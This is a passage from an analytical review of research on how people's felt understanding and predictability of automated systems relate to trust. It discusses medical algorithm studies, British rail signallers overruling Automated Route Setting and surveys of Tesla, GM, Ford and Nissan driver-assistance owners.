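Chromik and colleagues conclude that participants had overrated their understanding. That is probably right, but the final ratings may have been too low, because a disappointing score can make people underrate what they know. Most of the questions asked which band, about 20 percentage points wide, the AI's estimate would fall in, and the average forecast was only about one band away. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even after getting five of the eight questions right, which is far better than chance.

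### Changing how well people feel they understand

How well people feel they understand a system can affect whether they use it. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments on medical decisions with 2,699 people. Participants believed they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, which made them less willing to use the algorithm. Part of this difference was an illusion, because they overestimated how well they understood doctors.

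The British Psychological Society (BPS) reports related experiments in which some participants first had to explain how a person or an algorithm would reach a decision. This lowered their ratings of how well they understood either one, but the drop was larger for the person. In some cases the gap between the two ratings disappeared.

Cadario and colleagues also found that brief interventions meant to make people feel they understood the algorithm increased their willingness to use it. The approach also worked in Google advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer, in a study with 14,013 people. These results are good evidence that explaining an algorithm can increase its use, but weaker evidence that the feeling of understanding caused the increase, because an explanation also gives people information. People may have decided that the algorithm's method sounded medically sensible, much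 as Dzindolet's students excused an aid's errors after hearing a reason for them.

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they did not open it. People who had not read the explanation could not have learned from it how the algorithm worked or when it would fail. The researchers attribute this illusory understanding to a feeling of empowerment, and they found that it could lead people to rely on the algorithm without good grounds.

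Even so, a company that offers to explain its algorithm may seem honest, and people may rely on the algorithm for that reason, whether or not they feel they understand it. Both sets of experiments also concern how an algorithm works rather than when it fails. A patient may feel she knows how an app examines a mole but not feel able to predict which moles it will misjudge.

### Which causes which

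The correlation of 0.56 between felt predictability and trust has at least three possible explanations. People who feel able to predict a system may trust it more because they expect fewer surprises. People who trust a system may feel more able to predict it because they expect it to be right and watch it too little to notice when it isn't. Or something else, such as a smooth interface, may increase both.

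The size of the correlation doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If an interface's smoothness correlated at 0.75 with both felt predictability and trust, it would produce a correlation of about 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75) between them, even if neither affected the other.

An interface can change several impressions of a system at once. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a system that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, although its real accuracy was the same. A researcher who pooled the two groups would find trust and perceived accuracy correlated partly because of the interface. The effect did not appear when participants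 adjusted lists of words relevant to a text's topic, which is more a matter of opinion. Honeycutt and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, and an interface might affect felt predictability differently.

The heatmaps in the restaurant review experiment seem to be a case of this. Among people who could not type in their own sentences, those who saw heatmaps found the program about 0.3 points more predictable than those who saw bar charts. They also trusted it less than people who saw bar charts and found it equally predictable. If heatmaps really lowered trust, that would count against the idea that feeling able to predict a system always raises trust in it. But comparing people at the same level of felt predictability could have created the difference. Suppose each extra point of felt predictability normally goes with half a point more trust, and heatmaps add 0.3 points of felt predictability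 without affecting trust. At any given level of felt predictability, people who saw heatmaps will then have 0.15 points less trust than people who saw bar charts.

The best evidence, from the experiments on medical algorithms and unopened explanations, is that felt understanding affects willingness to use a system. There is much less evidence that trust makes a system feel predictable, mainly because none of these experimenters changed trust and then measured felt predictability. Chromik and colleagues came close to a useful test of whether felt understanding affects trust, since felt understanding fell sharply when participants saw their results, but they did not also ask about trust at each stage. Even if they had, a fall in trust would have been ambiguous, because the results also showed participants how the AI behaved.

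A better experiment would change people's confidence without telling them anything about the system. After everyone had forecast the same program's answers, the experimenter could tell a random half that they had done better than most people and the other half that they had done worse, without revealing which forecasts were right. If confidence raises trust, the first group should trust the program more. To test whether trust raises confidence, the experimenter could tell some new participants that the program came from a respected laboratory and others that it came from an unknown company, then ask them all how predictable they found it. If both effects appeared, trust and confidence could reinforce each other, and a user could keep growing more confident in a system without learning anything about when it fails.

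## What drivers and rail operators do

In most experiments so far, people used a system for a few hours at most. Rail signallers and car owners may use the same automation for years, so they have more chances to learn when it fails, and a wrong prediction can do them more harm.

### Signallers who can overrule the automation

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed British signallers working with Automated Route Setting (ARS), which reads the timetable, sets routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some are late. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict its choices from experience. If they expect a bad choice, they can set the route themselves before ARS does, or stop ARS from working on that section of track. They can also turn it off altogether, but rarely do.

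The 21 signallers, all men, had each worked with ARS for at least five years. A researcher sat near each man for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and noted every five seconds what he was doing. Three men took part twice, which made 24 sessions at eight workstations in four signalling centres.

| Activity | Average share of the time | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and doing nothing else | 48% | 16% and 73% |
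| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4% and 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% and 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% and 19% |
| Communicating about trains | 8% | 0.4% and 21% |

The men also rated 19 statements about ARS. Balfe and her colleagues compared the three sessions at each workstation to identify who had intervened a lot or a little for that job, then compared the two groups' answers. Men who intervened little were more likely to agree that they trusted ARS, could rely on it, and understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. Men who intervened a lot were more likely to agree that ARS was very unpredictable and that they never knew what it was going to do.

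This is some of the most direct evidence from a real workplace that perceived predictability is associated with reliance, but it is not very consistent. Two other statements about predictability, on whether the signaller could predict ARS from moment to moment and whether it was very consistent, showed no significant difference. The time signallers spent monitoring was unrelated to any of their answers. Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand and to believe it was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions.

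Balfe and her colleagues suggest that in real safety-critical systems, understanding may matter more for trust than reliability or competence. But the signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. When everyone gives the same answer, it cannot be used to distinguish the signallers who intervene from those who don't, even if competence matters a great deal to all of them.

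The statistical results are also tentative. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of activity gave 57 comparisons. Nine were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. The comparison on intervention involved only 13 men. One signaller intervened far more on one of two trouble-free days at the same workstation than on the other, so a single session may be a poor guide to how much a signaller usually intervenes.

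One of the nine differences was that men who intervened little were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, even though it doesn't show which route it will set. They may have agreed because they liked the system overall, which could also have raised their ratings of how well they understood it.

The researchers didn't ask the signallers to forecast the next route, so the study can't show whether those who felt they understood ARS predicted it better. They also didn't record whether interventions reduced delays. A signaller who correctly expects ARS to send a slow train ahead of a fast one is right to intervene, though the researchers describe interventions as disuse. A signaller who always sets the route first never sees what ARS would have chosen, so intervening may keep ARS unpredictable to him.

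The signallers do seem to have trusted ARS in some situations more than others. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they trusted it, and most thought it less competent than themselves, yet only one chose to work without it. They could let it handle routine traffic and overrule it elsewhere, which participants in many laboratory experiments can't do.

### Taking over before the car fails

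Drivers of partly automated cars can step in too, but they have less time. These cars steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible, which engineers call Level 2 automation. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users. All had Autopilot, and 82% also used Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version that extended the automation beyond highways. The software they described dates from when Tesla offered FSD Beta only in North America, so the faults they mention may no longer occur.

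Many drivers took over before they saw a failure, because they expected one. One described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering whether the car would accelerate in time. "Sometimes I'm just not willing to find out," the driver said. Another driver pointed out that after taking over, you don't know whether the car would have made the turn by itself. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary.

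An unnecessary intervention can still be sensible. Let *p* be the chance that leaving the car alone leads to a crash, *L* the harm of the crash and *b* the bother of taking over. The driver should take over when pL is greater than b, which means when

p > b/L

If a crash is 100,000 times as bad as the inconvenience of taking over, a driver should take over whenever the risk of a crash is above 1 in 100,000. Almost all her interventions will then prove unnecessary, and she may expect the car to handle the situation every time. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a driver who intervenes predicted a failure, or that one who intervenes unnecessarily trusts the car too little.

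Some drivers stopped using the automation in unfamiliar places. One was willing to believe that FSD Beta could handle New York City, but had not tested it there enough to feel comfortable. Another used it almost all the time near home, but would leave it off for the first few days in a new city. These drivers relied on the car less where they felt less able to predict it, even when they had no particular reason to think it would do badly. In the navigation study that Lee and See cite, drivers instead relied on the automation less in familiar places, probably because they had learned only the roads, while the Tesla users had also learned how their cars behaved on them.

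Software updates can make such knowledge obsolete. One driver tested each new version of FSD Beta on the same stretches of road. If it did something really bad several times on one stretch, the driver stopped using it there until the next update. This is a reasonable experiment because it changes the software but not the road. But it covers only the places the driver already suspects, and an update could introduce a fault somewhere else.

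Other failures had no pattern that drivers could find. Several drivers described "phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slows for no visible reason. One car went from 80 to about 40 miles per hour in perfect weather, and its driver stopped using the automation for about a month. Another driver kept using it, but only when no other cars were around. Like people using the snowfall forecasts, this driver could tell when an error would be harmful without being able to predict when one would happen.

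Unpredictability was also a burden when nothing went wrong. One driver turned FSD Beta off when tired because it was stressful to keep wondering whether the car would slow down in the middle of an intersection. A driver who can't tell when a system will fail has to watch it all the time, and may find it easier to drive manually.

Nordhoff and De Winter recruited interviewees through Tesla forums and social media; 91% were men and 30% were engineers. People who join such groups, test updates and agree to a long interview probably think about failures more than most owners do. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons drivers can have for taking over, but not of how common each reason is.

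### Drivers who say they trust too much

In *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) drew on 103 interviews with users of partly automated cars and found that correctly understanding what the automation can and can't do did not guarantee proper use. The driver quoted in the title admitted using Autopilot "too liberally".

This confession makes more sense if trust is an attitude that can lag behind belief, as Lee and See's framework allows, than if trust is simply a forecast of how the system will perform. Someone who believes her forecast is too optimistic can lower it until she no longer believes that. But the driver may believe that the car could fail at any moment and still feel at ease. She may instead be describing her behaviour, in which case "I over-rely on Autopilot" would be more precise. Better information about failures would not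 help her much, because she already accepts that she should be more careful.

### Common failures that did not seem risky

In an earlier survey, *Autonomous Driving in the Real World*, Dikmen and Burns (2016) asked Tesla owners about Autopilot, years before FSD Beta, and about Summon, which moves the car without anyone driving it. Failures were extremely common, especially failures to detect lanes and uncomfortable changes of speed, but the owners did not consider them risky, which may be one reason drivers feel at ease. Most owners stressed that drivers should stay alert and know the limits of the technology.

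The owners may have been right that the failures they had experienced were harmless. If the car loses the lane on an empty road and the driver corrects it at once, nothing bad happens. But the harm depends on where the failure happens and whether the driver is watching. A driver who has corrected a hundred such failures while alert has learned little about what the same failure would do while she is reading a message.

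"Extremely common" also needs interpretation. *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021) reports that 62% of the owners in the 2016 survey had experienced at least one unexpected or unusual behaviour from Autopilot, but only 14% had experienced two or more. If these figures count occasions, 38% of owners had seen no such behaviour, 48% had seen it once and 14% had seen it more than once. Failures were therefore common across the group, even though most owners had seen at most one. A single failure is not enough to reveal a pattern, although an owner can still make up a theory to explain it.

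In *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dikmen and Burns (2017) reported that Tesla drivers trusted both systems highly. Drivers who had experienced unexpected behaviour trusted Autopilot less, but trust increased over time both for them and for other drivers. Drivers in the 2025 simulator experiment likewise regained trust in a car whose swerves they could not predict. Tesla drivers' trust also correlated with how much they thought they knew about the systems, which may differ from how much they actually knew.

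### What owners know about their cars

Between April 2020 and January 2021, DeGuzman and Donmez questioned 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, and 262 people who had never used either. The owners' cars came from 21 manufacturers. Participants answered 51 questions about adaptive cruise control and 38 about lane keeping, such as whether the system would have difficulty in glare. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, or chose "I don't know".

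The researchers added the confidence rating for each right answer, subtracted it for each wrong answer and counted "I don't know" as zero. They then rescaled the totals to run from 0% to 100%, so someone who answered "I don't know" to everything would score 50%.

| Questions about | People who had never used either system | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| Lane keeping | 54.5% | 55.9% |

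Owners scored hardly better than someone who admitted knowing nothing, and no better than people without the systems. Both groups answered about 40% of questions wrong when a mistake meant overestimating the system, but less than 25% when it meant underestimating it. For example, 37% of owners wrongly thought that lane keeping would steer to avoid a collision. Both groups' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7.

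Owners differed from non-owners mainly in their optimism. Whatever the question, they were more likely to say that the system could do the thing described, and they trusted it more. They seem to have had a higher opinion of the car without knowing more about it. The survey can't show that ownership caused this, since people who think highly of driver assistance may be more likely to buy it.

Among people without the systems, those who knew more about them trusted them less. Knowledge had no significant relationship with trust among owners. DeGuzman and Donmez conclude that knowledge stops mattering once drivers have experience, but their data don't show this. For cruise control, the estimated effect of knowledge on trust was −1.58 for non-owners (standard error 0.37) and −0.89 for owners (standard error 0.62). The difference of 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.72, so the effect may well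 be the same in both groups, and the sample of owners was probably too small to detect it.

In a later study, *Propensity to trust technology and subjective, but not objective, knowledge predict trust*, the same researchers (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) separated what people know from what they think they know. Of the two, only the second predicted trust, which agrees with the correlation between trust and self-rated knowledge among Tesla drivers. The result also resembles that of the restaurant review experiment, where trust was related to how predictable the system felt but barely to correct forecasts. In both studies, it is unclear whether these feelings of knowledge or predictability cause trust or trust causes them.

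A week of driving does not seem to be enough to correct drivers' misunderstandings. *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Mental Models of Autopilot?* reports on interviews with ten people who had no experience of adaptive cruise control before commuting in a Tesla Model S for a week. Most had a broadly correct idea of what Autopilot could do. Their misunderstandings concerned its limits, particularly in city driving, and their own role as supervisors. Misunderstanding their role is probably more dangerous than misunderstanding the limits, because drivers who supervise can also catch failures that nobody expected.

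### A limit that owners could see every day

Drivers know little about sudden braking, perhaps because such failures are rare, but some limits are easy to observe. To study one of these, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan vehicles between August 2023 and March 2024 (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024, *Design intent gets lost in translation*). They asked what the car does when the driver steers towards one side of the lane, for instance to leave more room for a truck.

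When the driver steered, lane centring stayed on in the Ford and Nissan systems of the time but switched off in Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise. Super Cruise could switch it back on once the driver had centred the car again. Across all four makes, most owners thought that their system stayed on.

Most Ford and Nissan owners were therefore right, but Tesla and GM owners gave similar answers and were wrong. People seem to have assumed the car would share the steering, and some happened to own a car that did. High prediction accuracy can thus reflect a design that matches people's assumptions more than anything they have learned.

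This finding also weakens the idea that drivers misunderstand their cars only because failures are rare. The system responds to steering the same way every time, and a driver can observe this whenever she moves over within her lane. Most of these owners used their system every time or almost every time they drove. Perhaps a driver who is steering has no reason to notice that the car has stopped helping, since the car goes where she steers it. The mistake matters when she relaxes her grip and expects the car to stay on course.

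Many owners were also wrong about when they could let go of the wheel. 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought that their systems let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although both systems required hands on the wheel. Optimism can't explain all of the errors, because 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought that their systems were not designed for extended hands-free driving, when they were.

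The owners then watched videos of their make of car driving itself. In one, the road was clear. In another, a pickup truck with a trailer swerved in and out of the next lane before the car overtook it.

| Make | Comfortable with the system steering, clear road | Comfortable, swerving truck | Thought they would steer better than the system, clear road | Thought they would steer better, swerving truck |
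|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 97% | 89% | 30% | 33% |
| GM | 90% | 85% | 31% | 39% |
| Ford | 90% | 83% | 34% | 45% |
| Nissan | 89% | 79% | 24% | 41% |

Comfort fell in every group, so the owners' trust had some temporal specificity, but not much. Even with the truck swerving ahead, at least 79% of each group were comfortable with the system steering. Tesla owners hardly changed their view of whether they or the system would steer better. These answers don't show that the owners were wrong, because the cars in the videos managed the situations shown, and imagining a swerving truck is less frightening than meeting one.

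Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 regular users for an earlier IIHS study, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. They found that 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their systems as self-driving, compared with 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. None of the three was self-driving. The design of Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving, may partly explain the gap, but the researchers note that the owners differed too. Because buyers chose their own cars, the survey doesn't show how much of the gap is due to design.

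### How uneventful driving raises confidence

Drivers in the United States have come to trust Level 2 automation more. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that from 2019 to 2025 drivers increasingly preferred it, considered it safer and had fewer concerns about it. Malfunction remained the most common concern at every level of automation. The rise in trust did not extend to all automation, as people became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars over the same years. The rise may be partly justified, because manufacturers kept changing their systems, but a trend in trust can't show whether trust rose faster than capability.

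Uneventful driving can raise a driver's confidence even if it has taught her very little. Suppose the driver with the theory about faded paint is undecided between two possibilities. Either lane keeping handles every tight bend, or it runs wide in 1 of every 20. She takes 200 drives without any trouble, but only five of them include a tight bend. If the second possibility were true, the chance of getting through five bends without a failure would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. By Bayes' rule, she should now be

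1 / (1 + 0.77) = 56%

sure that the system handles every tight bend, up from 50%. If she instead treats all 200 drives as tests of how it handles bends, she will be more than 99.99% sure. Her mistake is to count drives that would have gone well whichever possibility was true.

She may not even have five bends' worth of evidence. If she steered through two of them herself because they looked difficult, only three tested the system, and she should be about 54% sure. The Tesla users who took over because they expected a failure also missed the chance to see whether the system would have failed.

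Drivers may also lose knowledge they once had. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a study in which drivers learned the limitations of cruise control from an owner's manual, then forgot the ones they did not encounter. A driver may therefore start with a fairly complete list of limitations and end up remembering only the one or two she has encountered. The shorter list feels better supported to her than the full one did, because she has experienced every limitation still on it.

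In interviews described by LSE, Autopilot users said that because the system usually performs well, people learn to trust it too much and stop paying enough attention to take control when it behaves unexpectedly. DeGuzman and Donmez describe a 2018 test-track study in which 28% of drivers hit an inflatable car they had already seen, even though they had been trained on the system's limits. Many later said they had trusted or expected the system to deal with it. The US National Transportation Safety Board has found that overreliance on driver assistance contributed to several crashes on real roads.

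DeGuzman and Donmez cite recordings of everyday driving in which drivers were five times as likely to browse on their phones when cruise control and lane keeping were both active. Recordings are better evidence than a questionnaire, since drivers may not admit to using a phone. But drivers probably switch the systems on when the road is easy, and might have looked at their phones more on those roads anyway.

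Experience does not always raise trust. In DeGuzman and Donmez's 2021 survey, owners who used cruise control on most drives trusted it somewhat less than those who used it less often, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). An earlier analysis of the same survey found that trial and error was the only learning method associated with a better understanding of cruise control. Owners who learned about lane keeping that way also trusted it less than other owners did. Using a system may correct a driver's beliefs about it if it goes wrong often enough for her to notice and she tries to find out why.

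Surveys of current users tend to miss the people whose trust fell furthest. Suppose that after a year, trust has risen among 70 of 100 buyers and fallen among the other 30, 20 of whom have stopped using the system. A survey of the remaining 80 would find that trust had risen among 88% of them, compared with 70% of all buyers. Both IIHS surveys have this limitation because they recruited people who regularly used their systems. Surveys of owners also leave out other people who drive the same cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) notes that many studies have focused on recent buyers of new vehicles, and its own large survey also examined drivers' knowledge and experience of used and borrowed cars.

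Researchers disagree about whether more dependable cars will make drivers' confidence more or less justified. In their survey of shared steering, Mueller and colleagues describe two sides of this debate. One side argues that a system that nearly always works leads drivers to overestimate its abilities. The other argues that reliable performance makes a car's behaviour as predictable as possible. Both could be right, since a driver may predict the car's ordinary behaviour very well but its rare failures very badly.

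Mueller and her colleagues suggest that shared steering could satisfy both sides. A driver with her hands on the wheel can feel small corrections she could not see, so she learns something about how the car handles each bend without waiting for it to fail. In their survey, owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would take both hands off the wheel near the swerving truck. However, they were answering questions about a video, and drivers who prefer to hold the wheel may have chosen those cars for that reason.
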